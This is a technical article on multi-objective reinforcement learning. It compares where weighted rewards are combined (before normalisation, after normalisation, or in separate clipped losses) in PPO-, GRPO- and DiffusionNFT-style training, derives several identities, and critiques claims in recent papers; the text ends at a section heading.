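# Early and late reward scalarization in multi-objective policy optimisation, and whether weighted sums can recover the full Pareto front

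## Several rewards and the points at which they can be added up

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by letting it act, scoring the result with a reward, and adjusting the model's parameters to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Standard methods assume a single reward, but designers often want several things at once. For example, a walking robot should move fast and use little energy, and a language model should answer correctly and briefly. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each objective. Each update must still move the parameters in one direction, so at some point between scoring and the update, the training code has to combine the rewards into a single number. This step is called scalarization, and its most common form is a weighted sum.

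In *ParetoSlider*, Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026) trained an image editor on photographs of faces, with instructions such as changing the hair colour to silver. Every output received two rewards. For the first, a vision-language model compared the source with the result and rated how well the edit followed the instruction. The second measured how much of the source was preserved, using the cosine similarity between the two images' vectors from CLIP, a network that maps images to vectors. The rewards conflict because an editor that returns the photograph untouched gets the highest preservation score but fails the instruction. In one published example, the editor turns a woman's portrait into an armoured fantasy warrior. Her freckles remain when preservation has most of the weight and disappear as weight shifts to the instruction.

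### Returns, dominance and preferences

For a prompt $c$ and an output $x$, the $M$ reward functions produce a reward vector $(r_1(x,c), \dots, r_M(x,c))$. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ on reward $m$ is the average of that reward over prompts and over the outputs that the policy generates:

$$J_m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_m(x,c)\right].$$

In control tasks, rewards arrive at every time step, and the return is their discounted sum over an episode. The definitions below apply unchanged.

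One policy dominates another if its expected return is at least as high on every reward and strictly higher on at least one. Returns of (0.6, 0.9) dominate (0.5, 0.9). Between (0.6, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.7) there is no dominance either way, and choosing between them takes a preference. A policy that no achievable policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the return vectors of all such policies make up the Pareto front. (Golan and colleagues use the word for the set of policies rather than for their returns; nothing below depends on the difference.)

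A preference vector $w = (w_1, \dots, w_M)$ states the desired trade-off. Its entries are non-negative and sum to one. Linear scalarization uses it to rank policies by one number:

$$J_w(\pi) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m J_m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m r_m(x,c)\right].$$

As *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out, a weighted sum fixes the rate at which gains on one criterion make up for losses on another. With $w = (0.3, 0.7)$, a loss of 0.07 in preservation cancels a gain of about 0.16 in instruction-following, whether the source is nearly intact or already badly damaged.

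The second equality in the formula settles whether the rewards can be combined before or after taking the expectation, which is a separate question from early versus late scalarization. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes between applying a utility function to the expected reward vector and applying it inside the expectation. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) links the choice to whether the user cares about the outcome of each episode or the average over many. For a nonlinear utility, the two can differ sharply. Suppose the utility is the smaller of the two rewards, and an editor produces with equal probability either a perfect copy, scoring (0, 1), or a perfect edit that ignores the source, scoring (1, 0). The average vector is (0.5, 0.5), with utility 0.5, yet every output has utility 0. For a weighted sum,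 the two orders always agree, because the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages. This leaves open where the sum enters the calculation of an update.

To serve users with different preferences, a developer can train one policy per preference vector, as Golan and colleagues did for a baseline of five separate models. Alternatively, the developer can make the preference vector an input, so that a single preference-conditioned policy $\pi(x \mid c, w)$ covers all of them and the user can adjust the weights with a slider after training. Golan and colleagues draw a preference vector for each prompt during training. They usually draw it at random from all possible mixtures, but with a fixed probability they draw it from the edges of the range, including the corners where one reward has all the weight. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned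 Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar method for simulated robots, called D3PO, which draws a new vector whenever an episode ends.

### Advantages, clipping and groups

A reward of 8 means little until one knows what the policy usually scores. Policy-gradient methods therefore work with the advantage $A$, which measures how much better a sampled action or output scored than the policy's average in the same situation. The basic update moves the parameters $\theta$ along

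$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A\right],$$

where $s$ is the situation and $a$ the action. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Repeating this step many times on the same samples tends to wreck the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a remedy, PPO, that became a standard method. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old policy that produced the sample, so that $\rho = 1$ at the start. PPO maximises

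$$L^{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right)\right],$$

typically with $\epsilon = 0.2$. (The loss to minimise is the negative of this quantity; the literature uses "loss" for both.) If $A = +1$, the objective rises with $\rho$ up to 1.2 and is flat from there on, so the gradient vanishes and the incentive to move further is gone. If $A = -1$ and $\rho$ has drifted up to 1.3, the minimum picks the unclipped term, $-1.3$, and the gradient still pushes the probability back down. Clipping thus blocks further movement in the direction that the advantage favours and leaves corrections alone, which makes the sign of $A$ decisive. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and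 $-0.39$ with neither clipping nor a penalty. One task, a running half-cheetah, accounts for the negative value.

PPO usually estimates the policy's average score with a second network. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without it. The policy generates a group of outputs for the same prompt, and the group itself serves as the yardstick:

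$$A^{(i)} = \frac{r^{(i)} - \mu}{\sigma + \delta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division by $\sigma$ is contested even for a single reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it enlarges the advantages on prompts where the answers vary little in correctness, and that dropping it has a cost too, since questions with only a few correct answers among many wrong ones then count for less. With several rewards, the same division also affects what the weights mean.

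Standard GRPO feeds its advantages into PPO's clipped objective, which limits the effect of the probability ratio. *OR Else* (2026) describes the advantages and the loss as separable design choices, so a developer can change either one and keep the other. Golan and colleagues, for example, use a different loss to train image generators. They build on DiffusionNFT, a training method for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. DiffusionNFT uses no probability ratio and instead clips the advantage itself, to between −5 and 5 in their settings. It then converts the result into a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the loss pulls the model towards or away from a sampled image.

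### One edit, from score to gradient

Suppose the editor produces four versions of one photograph, and the user favours preservation, with $w = (0.3, 0.7)$. Instruction-following is scored from 0 to 10 and preservation from 0 to 1; the scores here are invented. Edit A follows the instruction well but damages the source, so its raw rewards are (8, 0.7). The group means are 6 and 0.8, which gives raw advantages of (+2, −0.1). Dividing by the standard deviations, 2 and 0.1, gives normalised advantages of (+1, −1). The training code then computes either a single loss or one loss per reward, and then a gradient.

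Early scalarization adds the weighted rewards together at the start of this chain. The weighted reward of edit A is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 2.89, and the group mean is 2.36. The advantage is therefore +0.53, or +0.88 after division by the group's standard deviation of 0.60, and it is used in a single clipped loss. Weighting the two raw advantages instead of the rewards gives the same +0.53, so "early scalarization" covers both variants.

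Normalise-then-sum scalarization computes a normalised advantage for each reward, then takes their weighted sum. For edit A, the sum is 0.3 × (+1) + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.40. As before, one number enters one loss, but its sign is now reversed.

Late scalarization never adds the advantages. Each goes into a loss of its own, and the weights apply to the results:

$$L^{\text{late}}(\theta) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\min\left(\rho A_m,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_m\right)\right].$$

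| Edit | Raw rewards (instruction, preservation) | Early: one number | Normalise-then-sum: one number | Late: one number per loss, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 0.7 | +0.88 | −0.40 | +1 and −1 |
| B | 8, 0.9 | +1.11 | +1.00 | +1 and +1 |
| C | 4, 0.9 | −0.88 | +0.40 | −1 and +1 |
| D | 4, 0.7 | −1.11 | −1.00 | −1 and −1 |

All three rules favour B and disfavour D, but they differ on A and C, where the rewards conflict. Contrary to the stated preference, early scalarization makes the damaging edit A more likely and the careful edit C less likely, because the instruction scores span four points and the preservation scores span only 0.2. Normalising the scores removes this difference in scale.

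In the late column, $\rho$ equals 1 at the first gradient step and nothing is clipped, so the two losses for edit A combine into a push of 0.3 × (+1) + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.40, the same as under normalise-then-sum. The two rules can differ only once clipping removes the gradient from one reward's loss but not the other's. If late scalarization uses raw advantages instead, the first push is 0.3 × (+2) + 0.7 × (−0.1) = +0.53, which is the early result before division. In this example, the reversal for edit A therefore comes from normalisation, not from using separate losses.

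Published methods add up the rewards at all three points. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes summing the rewards and running GRPO on the total as the usual practice for language models, and shows that this can lose information. Suppose a question has two answers, each scored by two pass-or-fail tests, and one answer fails both. GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other answer passes one test or both. The paper's method, also called GDPO, normalises each reward before adding, which gives ±0.71 if the other answer passes one test and ±1.41 if it passes both. It then normalises the sums across the whole batch, which keeps their size stable as the number of rewards grows. The *ABot-OCR Technical Report* (2026) uses the same sequence, followed by one clipped loss, for a document-reading model with four rewards, for text, formulas, tables and structure. SAW, a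 comparison method in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), also normalises each reward first, but then weights the resulting advantages by a factor based on the coefficient of variation, a measure of spread relative to the mean.

The idea of applying the weights at a later step predates these methods. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang et al., 2021) splits each update into an improvement step, which constructs a better distribution over actions, and a projection step, which fits the network to it. Ordinary linear scalarization applies the weights during improvement, where the scale of each objective affects its influence. The paper's algorithm, DiME, constructs one improved distribution per objective and weights only the fitting losses. This removes the effect of scale only if the improvement step is itself insensitive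 to scale, for example because a temperature for each objective adapts until the new distribution lies a fixed distance from the old. That temperature serves the same purpose as per-reward normalisation in GRPO-style methods.

### What authors mean by "late"

The vocabulary is not settled, and the same word covers different changes to the algorithm.

| Work | Authors' term | Each reward normalised separately? | Where the weights enter |
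|---|---|---|---|
| Golan and colleagues | late scalarization | yes | after one loss per reward |
| Ambadkar and colleagues | late-stage weighting | not in the formal definition, but in the experiments | after one clipped loss per reward |
| Ambadkar and colleagues | mid-stage vectorial scalarization | yes | before a single clipped loss |
| Liu and colleagues | decoupled normalization | yes | before a single clipped loss |

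Golan and colleagues use the term "late scalarization" for two changes. In their introduction, they describe it as normalising the advantages separately before the weighted sum, which also describes GDPO. Their algorithm, however, also computes a separate loss for each reward. The "early" variant in their comparison combines the rewards "at the advantage normalization stage", which could mean just before or just after the normalisation.

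Ambadkar and colleagues treat clipping each objective separately as the defining feature. They draw the boundary between early and mid-stage less clearly. They classify MOPPO, an earlier multi-objective version of PPO, as early because its clipped loss takes a single number, but MOPPO rescales each advantage before summing, which matches their own formula for the mid-stage variant. One of their propositions also describes the mid-stage variant as weighting first and normalising afterwards, the reverse of that formula. Read literally, this would erase the preferences, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant positive factor.

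*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares "scalarized rewards" with "scalarized advantages" rather than using the terms "early" and "late". In its test, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding lava, and both methods use the same lava penalty weights. With summed rewards, a weight of just 0.01 brought lava visits close to their minimum, whereas summed advantages gave gradual control over lava visits as the weight rose.

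From here on, "early" means applying the weights to rewards or unnormalised advantages before computing a single policy loss. "Normalise-then-sum" means normalising separately for each reward, taking the weighted sum, and then computing a single loss, as GDPO does. "Late" means computing one policy loss per reward and applying the weights only to those losses, whether the advantages inside them are raw or normalised. An experiment that moves from early scalarization on raw rewards to late scalarization on normalised advantages changes two things at once, so its result cannot show which change mattered.

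### Two separate questions

The worked example gives reason to expect that the point at which rewards are summed can matter, through the scale of the rewards and through clipping. Proofs about the update and experiments that vary one factor at a time are needed to establish whether the effect is large in practice and which of the two mechanisms causes it.

The other question is whether a weighted sum can reach the whole Pareto front, even with a perfect optimiser. Suppose an editor could achieve only three return vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another, so all three lie on the front. But (0.4, 0.4) has a weighted return of 0.4 under every preference vector, while the better of the other two always reaches at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the compromise. Weighted sums recover a convex coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains a best one for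 every preference vector. Such a set may omit points that lie in a dent of the front. Ambadkar and colleagues accept this limit for their own method and attribute its gains to better optimisation within it. How much the limit matters depends on whether real policies produce fronts with dents.

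## Proofs about clipping: when the order of weighting matters

Most of the arithmetic between a reward and a gradient is linear. A step is linear if applying it to a weighted sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and then summing with the same weights. Adding up discounted rewards has this property, and so do subtracting a group mean, multiplying by the gradient of a log-probability, averaging over samples and differentiating. The weights can therefore move past any of these steps without changing the outcome:

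$$\sum_{m} w_m\, \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A_m\right] = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \sum_{m} w_m A_m\right].$$

The left side computes one gradient per reward and then weights the gradients, while the right side weights the advantages and then computes one gradient. Both give the same vector, no matter how sharply the rewards conflict, so operations applied after the gradient is computed, such as a cap on its length or the optimiser's step-size rule, have the same input.

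The linear relation above needs a small qualification for PPO, whose advantages depend on a learned estimate of the policy's average score. D3PO trains one network with a separate output for each reward, whereas an early-scalarizing method may train a network on the weighted return. Exact estimates would satisfy the relation, but trained networks make errors that need not add up in the same way. GRPO avoids this problem because the group mean of a weighted reward is exactly the weighted sum of the group means.

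Two common steps are not linear. Normalisation divides by a standard deviation that depends on the rewards, and clipping depends on the sign of the advantage. To isolate clipping, we hold the advantages $A_1, \dots, A_M$ fixed and compare one clipped loss on their weighted sum with one clipped loss per reward. This compares late scalarization with early scalarization if the advantages are raw, and with normalise-then-sum if they are normalised. The algebra is the same, so "single loss" below refers to either early or normalise-then-sum scalarization.

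### Three cases for one sampled action

For a sampled action with probability ratio $\rho$, the push is the factor multiplying $\nabla_\theta \rho$ in the action's gradient. A positive push makes the action more likely. For one reward with advantage $A$, PPO's push equals $A$, except that it is zero when $A > 0$ and $\rho > 1+\epsilon$, or when $A < 0$ and $\rho < 1-\epsilon$. With a single loss, PPO checks these conditions once, using the sign of the combined advantage $\sum_m w_m A_m$, whereas late scalarization checks them separately for each reward.

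Ambadkar and colleagues work out the consequences in their Lemma F.1. If the ratio is inside the clip range, from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, neither exception applies to any reward, so the push is $\sum_m w_m A_m$ under both rules, whatever the signs of the advantages.

This case includes the first gradient step after sampling, where every ratio is 1. A training run that takes only one gradient step per batch of samples is therefore always in this case. D3PO splits each batch into 32 minibatches and passes over the batch several times, so only the first step has every ratio at exactly 1. On later steps, the two rules can differ only through samples whose ratio is below 0.8 or above 1.2.

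In the lemma's next case, the ratio is outside the clipping range and all the advantages have the same sign. The combined advantage then has that sign too, so every per-reward check gives the same result as the single check. Clipping therefore zeroes either all the gradient terms or none of them, and the two gradients are again equal.

The remaining case is a ratio outside the range with advantages of opposite signs. Let $P$ be the weighted sum of the positive advantages and $N$ the weighted sum of the absolute values of the negative ones, so that the combined advantage is $P - N$. The pushes are as follows.

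| Ratio | Push with a single loss | Push with late scalarization |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the clip range | $P - N$ | $P - N$ |
| Above $1+\epsilon$ | 0 if $P \geq N$, otherwise $P - N$ | $-N$ |
| Below $1-\epsilon$ | 0 if $P \leq N$, otherwise $P - N$ | $+P$ |

Subtracting one column from the other shows that, outside the clip range, late scalarization adds a push of size $\min(P, N)$ that always points back towards the range. The lemma implies this but does not state it.

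Ambadkar and colleagues illustrate the conflicting case with two rewards, each weighted 0.5, whose advantages are +1 and −0.9. The ratio is above the clip range, for example 1.3 with $\epsilon = 0.2$. The combined advantage is $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0.9 = +0.05$. Because this is positive and the ratio is already too high, the single loss has zero gradient. With late scalarization, the reward with advantage +1 also contributes nothing, but the reward with advantage −0.9 is not clipped, so the gradient is $0.5 \times (-0.9)\,\nabla_\theta \rho = -0.45\,\nabla_\theta \rho$.

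### Which signal survives

Ambadkar and colleagues interpret this example as showing that early scalarization destroys a valid learning signal. In their account, late weighting preserves that signal and correctly pushes the policy away from an action that harms the second reward.

A user who weights the two rewards equally gains slightly from this action, because its combined advantage is +0.05, but the late gradient makes the action less likely. Above the clip range, the reward with the positive advantage contributes no gradient, so the effective weights are 0 and 0.5 instead of 0.5 and 0.5. The remaining gradient carries real information about the other reward, but it does not reflect the trade-off that the user asked for.

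The gradient can also be zero without conflicting rewards. Standard PPO with a single reward produces no gradient when the advantage is +0.05 and the ratio is 1.3.

Late scalarization can be defended by considering the whole range of ratios. In the example, the late objective rises with a slope of 0.05 until the ratio reaches 1.2, then falls with a slope of 0.45. Its maximum is at 1.2, so the action should still end up more likely than it was under the old policy. The single-loss objective also rises until 1.2 but is flat beyond it. Both rules therefore favour making the action more likely, but only the late rule lowers its probability again after an overshoot.

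The ratio can overshoot the range even when an action's own advantage is tiny, because all actions share the same network parameters and an update for one sample also changes the ratios of others. The pull back can then be strong. In the example it is nine times the upward push, so the two balance if the ratio is above the range on one step in ten and inside it on the rest. If the ratio is above the range more often than that, the average push is downward, even though the user should welcome the action.

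The opposite case occurs when the ratio is below the clipping range. If the example's advantages are changed to +0.9 and −1 and the ratio is 0.7, the combined advantage is −0.05 and the single loss has zero gradient. Late scalarization still pushes the action up by 0.45, even though the action is slightly worse than average under the stated weights.

Ambadkar and colleagues also argue that tuning $\epsilon$ cannot fix the lost gradient. A ratio could fall outside the clipping range for any value of $\epsilon$, but a wider range includes more of the samples, and the two rules agree on those samples. How often the disputed case arises therefore depends on $\epsilon$.

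### A more cautious objective

The lemma concerns gradients, but the values of the two objectives are also simply related. For a fixed ratio, write the clipped objective of one sample as a function of its advantage:

$$f(A) = \min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right).$$

This is the lower of two straight lines through the origin, and the lower of two straight lines is always a concave function. For a concave function, the value at a weighted average is at least as high as the weighted average of the values (Jensen's inequality). The minimum also cannot exceed its first argument. Together, these facts give

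$$\sum_m w_m f(A_m) \;\leq\; f\left(\sum_m w_m A_m\right) \;\leq\; \rho \sum_m w_m A_m.$$

The late objective is on the left, the single-loss objective is in the middle, and the weighted objective without clipping is on the right. All three are quantities to maximise. Standard PPO already maximises a pessimistic version of the unclipped objective, and late scalarization is even more pessimistic. In the example with a ratio of 1.3, the values from left to right are 0.015, 0.06 and 0.065.

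The gap between the late and single-loss objectives has an exact form. Let $d(\rho)$ be the distance from the ratio to the nearest edge of the clip range, with $d(\rho) = 0$ inside it. Checking the cases in the table gives

$$f\left(\sum_m w_m A_m\right) - \sum_m w_m f(A_m) = \min(P, N)\; d(\rho).$$

In the example, $\min(0.5, 0.45) \times 0.1 = 0.045$, which is the difference between 0.06 and 0.015. Late scalarization in PPO is therefore equivalent to a single clipped loss plus a penalty for leaving the clip range. The penalty grows with the disagreement between the rewards about the action and is zero when they agree.

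This offers a plausible reason why late scalarization might train better. PPO's clipping does not by itself bring back a ratio that has strayed, so a restoring force could stabilise training by controlling the size of updates more tightly. An experiment could test this by adding a drift penalty to a single-loss method in two versions, one with the penalty proportional to the disagreement and one with the penalty applied regardless of it. If both versions matched late scalarization, the benefit would not depend on keeping the rewards separate.

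The penalty is also zero throughout the clip range, including at $\rho = 1$, where each round of updates begins, and this limits what late scalarization can achieve. If the weighted gradient at the current policy is exactly zero, the first step is zero under both rules, the ratios stay at 1, and the policy does not move. With exact averages, both rules therefore stop at the same policies. The order of weighting can change the path of training and which of these policies it reaches, but it cannot stabilise a trade-off that is unstable under the weighted sum.

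### What the cancellation figures measure

To support their account, Ambadkar and colleagues report that early scalarization cancels up to 50–65% of the advantage magnitude at each update, in tasks that include a simulated four-legged robot and a discrete benchmark called Fruit Tree. The theoretical counterpart is their Proposition F.2, which applies the triangle inequality:

$$\left|\sum_m w_m A_m\right| \leq \sum_m w_m |A_m|.$$

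The inequality is strict whenever two rewards with positive weight have advantages of opposite signs. In terms of $P$ and $N$, the left side is $|P - N|$ and the right side is $P + N$, so the cancelled amount is $2\min(P, N)$. In the example above, 0.90 of the total 0.95 cancels, or about 95%.

Late scalarization never applies a push of size $P + N$ to an action on which the rewards conflict, although the proposition describes $P + N$ as the magnitude available to it before clipping. As the table shows, the push is $P - N$ inside the clip range, $-N$ above it and $+P$ below it. When the ratio is 1, both rules push the example's action up by 0.05. Late scalarization keeps the +0.5 and the −0.45 in separate losses, but summing the gradients cancels them as much as summing the advantages would.

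The reported percentages are measured at the summation step, before clipping, so they do not show how much the two rules differ. That depends on the share of the cancelled magnitude that falls on samples outside the clip range. On those samples, the rules differ by $\min(P, N)$, which is only half of the cancelled amount. If a tenth of the cancelled magnitude fell on such samples, changing the order would alter the pushes by a twentieth of the cancelled magnitude. Ambadkar and colleagues state that clipping affects a substantial fraction of updates and cite their experiments, but they report no clipping rate there.

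High cancellation also does not necessarily indicate unusual conflict. If two advantages are independent and normally distributed with equal spread and equal weights, opposing signs cancel 29% of their total magnitude on average. For $M$ such rewards the expected share is $1 - 1/\sqrt{M}$, which gives 42% for three rewards and 67% for nine. The measure therefore rises with the number of rewards even if no two are negatively correlated.

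The paper also measures the cosine similarity between the gradients of two rewards, and a similar baseline applies. When the cosine is negative, following one gradient would, to first order, worsen the other reward. Ambadkar and colleagues find that rewards often align early in training, while a robot is still learning to stay upright, and conflict more as the policy approaches the Pareto front. On a simulated humanoid and on a building-heating task with nine objectives, the share of steps with a negative cosine often levels off between 30% and 55%. Two random directions have a negative cosine half of the time, so these rates are close to what unrelated objectives would produce. The rates do show that the training algorithm must often handle conflicting gradients, but it must handle the same conflicts under either order of weighting.

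A small combined advantage can also be accurate. If an action helps one reward about as much as it hurts another, and the user weights them equally, then a combined advantage of +0.05 is the correct estimate of the action's value to that user.

### From larger pushes to a ranking of methods

Ambadkar and colleagues combine their results to rank late-stage weighting first at preserving gradients, their mid-stage variant (normalise-then-sum) second, and early scalarization last. They claim this ranking holds when rewards conflict and some ratios lie outside the clip range.

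The first part of the ranking is correct for the size of the push on a single sample. Given the same advantages, the late push is never smaller in absolute value than the single-loss push, and it is strictly larger when the rewards conflict and the ratio is outside the clipping range. But the gradient for a whole batch need not be larger, because the extra pushes point downward for ratios above the range and upward for ratios below it, so they can offset one another across samples.

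The ranking also depends on how the signal is defined. If it is the push of the unclipped weighted objective, $P - N$, the hierarchy is reversed, because the single loss is closer to this value on every conflicting sample. Above the clip range, late scalarization differs from it by $P$. The single loss differs by $P - N$ if the combined advantage is positive, and not at all if it is negative. The same holds below the range with the roles of $P$ and $N$ exchanged. In the example, the unclipped push is +0.05, the single loss gives 0 and late scalarization gives −0.45.

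PPO clips because the unclipped gradient becomes unreliable far from the old policy, so closeness to that gradient is not its goal either. We can't tell from either ranking which rule yields higher returns, and the paper proves no bound on returns for any of the three. In its ablations, the methods fall in the same order as in the hierarchy, but that evidence is experimental and separate from the proofs.

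Proposition F.3 in the paper shows that early and mid-stage scalarization are identical if no reward is normalised separately, because both pass the same number to the same clipped loss. Any advantage of mid-stage over early scalarization, the lower half of the hierarchy, must therefore come from rescaling the rewards, not from clipping.

### DiffusionNFT: a loss with a different kind of clipping

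Golan and colleagues cite D3PO as the precedent for late scalarization in their image and video generators, but their loss has no probability ratio, so Lemma F.1 does not apply to it. Ambadkar and colleagues themselves caution that late-stage weighting relies on PPO's clipping and does not transfer easily to algorithms without it.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, built the loss from a standard training task for image generators. The training code mixes a generated image $x_0$ with random noise $\xi$. From the mixture, the network has to predict the velocity $v = \xi - x_0$, which points from the image to the noise. Let $v_\theta$ be the prediction of the model in training and $v_{\text{old}}$ that of an older copy. Two blends of these predictions enter the loss:

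$$v_+ = (1-\beta)\, v_{\text{old}} + \beta\, v_\theta, \qquad v_- = (1+\beta)\, v_{\text{old}} - \beta\, v_\theta.$$

The blend $v_+$ moves with the model and $v_-$ moves against it. The loss for one image is a mixture of their squared errors, with an interpolation weight $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$L(q) = q\, \|v_+ - v\|^2 + (1-q)\, \|v_- - v\|^2, \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \text{clip}\left(A/c,\, -1,\, 1\right).$$

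Here $c$ is the clip threshold for the advantage. The loss pulls the model towards the image if $q$ is above 0.5 and away from it if $q$ is below.

Golan and colleagues give each reward its own interpolation weight $q_m$ and argue that separate losses preserve the structure of each reward until the final aggregation. But the reward affects the loss only through $q$, and the loss is linear in $q$. Since the preference weights sum to one,

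$$\sum_m w_m L(q_m) = L\left(\sum_m w_m q_m\right).$$

The weighted sum of separate losses is thus one loss with an averaged interpolation weight. If no advantage exceeds the threshold in absolute value, the clip function changes nothing and the average becomes

$$\sum_m w_m q_m = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2c} \sum_m w_m A_m,$$

which is exactly the interpolation weight that the combined advantage would have produced. With per-reward normalisation, late scalarization and normalise-then-sum are then the same algorithm, apart from rounding. Unlike the agreement in PPO, this one holds at every gradient step and not just the first.

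The result still holds under two refinements. Zheng and colleagues rescale each error by its own average size instead of using the plain squared errors. This speeds up training, and the loss is still linear in $q$ because the rescaling depends on the predictions and not on the reward. Golan and colleagues also add a penalty, outside the weighted sum, that keeps the model near its pretrained state.

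Expanding the plain squared errors shows where the restraint on the update comes from. Writing $e = v_{\text{old}} - v$ and $u = v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}$, the loss is

$$L(q) = \|e\|^2 + \beta^2 \|u\|^2 + 2\beta\,(2q - 1)\, e \cdot u.$$

The middle term keeps the model close to its older copy, with the same strength whether the rewards agree or conflict. DiffusionNFT therefore has no equivalent of the disagreement penalty that late scalarization creates in PPO.

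If advantages did exceed the threshold, the order of weighting could reverse the direction of the update. With a threshold of 1, weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and advantages of +3 and −1, the combined advantage is +0.6, so $q = 0.8$ and the model moves towards the image. With separate losses, each advantage is clipped before weighting, which cuts the +3 to +1. The weighted sum is then −0.2, so $q = 0.4$ and the model moves away from the image. In this setting, late scalarization limits how far one extreme score can outweigh the other rewards.

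The threshold and the group size determine whether this can happen in the published experiments. Golan and colleagues use a threshold of 5 and 24 samples per prompt in their main image, editing and video models. They normalise each reward by the mean and standard deviation of the samples that share a prompt and a preference vector.

A normalised score in a group of $K$ cannot be arbitrarily large, because an outlier also inflates the standard deviation. Suppose one sample lies $x$ above the group mean. The deviations of the other $K-1$ samples must add up to $-x$, and their squares add up to at least $x^2/(K-1)$, the value when all of them are equal. The variance is therefore at least

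$$\sigma^2 \geq \frac{1}{K}\left(x^2 + \frac{x^2}{K-1}\right) = \frac{x^2}{K-1},$$

so the normalised score $x/\sigma$ is at most $\sqrt{K-1}$. By symmetry, the same limit applies to scores below the mean. Dividing by $K-1$ instead of $K$ in the variance, as some software does, makes the limit slightly lower.

For 24 samples, the limit is $\sqrt{23} \approx 4.80$, which is below the threshold of 5. The settings list two preference subgroups per prompt for text-to-image and video generation and four for editing. If these subgroups divide the 24 samples evenly, the groups contain 12 or 6 samples and the limits fall to 3.32 and 2.24. Clipping never changes a value in either case, because it can only take effect in groups of at least 27 samples.

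The conclusion depends on using each group's own standard deviation. Zheng and colleagues also allow normalising by a global standard deviation, in which case the limit of $\sqrt{K-1}$ does not apply, because one prompt's scores may be spread far more widely than the rest. Their formula also clips at one unit of the normalising factor. If that factor is a single standard deviation and the scores are normally distributed, about a third of the images exceed the cut-off, and separate losses would often give different updates from a combined loss.

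With the procedure and settings that Golan and colleagues describe, computing the losses separately has no effect by itself. If their "early" comparison model sums the rewards before normalising, any systematic difference from the late model must come from the normalisation. If it normalises each reward first, the two models use the same update rule, and any difference between them could only come from chance or details of the code.

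## Proofs about normalisation: what rescaling each reward does to the weights

Normalisation affects every advantage from the first gradient step and largely determines how much each reward counts, whereas clipping changes the update only for samples whose probability has drifted far from the old policy.

Take a group of $K$ outputs for one prompt. Let $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ be the mean and standard deviation of reward $m$ in the group, and let $\sigma_w$ be the standard deviation of the weighted totals. Leaving out the tiny constant in the denominators, early scalarization in GRPO gives output $i$ the advantage

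$$A^{(i)}_{\text{early}} = \frac{1}{\sigma_w} \sum_{m} w_m \left(r_m^{(i)} - \mu_m\right),$$

and normalise-then-sum scalarization gives it

$$A^{(i)}_{\text{norm}} = \sum_{m} w_m\, \frac{r_m^{(i)} - \mu_m}{\sigma_m} = \sum_{m} \frac{w_m}{\sigma_m} \left(r_m^{(i)} - \mu_m\right).$$

*Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two orders for a model that turns MIDI files into code, with separate rewards for faithfulness and readability.

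In the early formula all rewards share one divisor, so the ratios between the weights survive. In the other formula each weight $w_m$ becomes an effective weight $w_m/\sigma_m$. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, carry this over to the expected update. If the group statistics count as constants, GDPO follows the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\sum_m \frac{w_m}{\sigma_m(c)}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\left[r_m(x,c)\right]\right],$$

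where $\sigma_m(c)$ is the standard deviation on prompt $c$. GDPO's last step, normalising across the batch, does not undo this. As *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* proves, the sums already average zero over the batch, so the step divides all of them by the same positive number. Late scalarization on normalised advantages has the same effective weights wherever nothing is clipped.

The weights must be applied after the division, because normalisation would otherwise cancel them. Equation 7 of Ambadkar and colleagues, which defines their mid-stage variant, follows this order, but their Proposition F.4 puts the weights inside the normalisation. Its proof correctly shows that normalising $cx$ does not give $c$ times the normalised $x$, but equation 7 does not apply the weights before normalising. The proposition therefore cannot support the ranking of mid-stage above early scalarization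 that the paper derives from it.

### Two groups of four outputs

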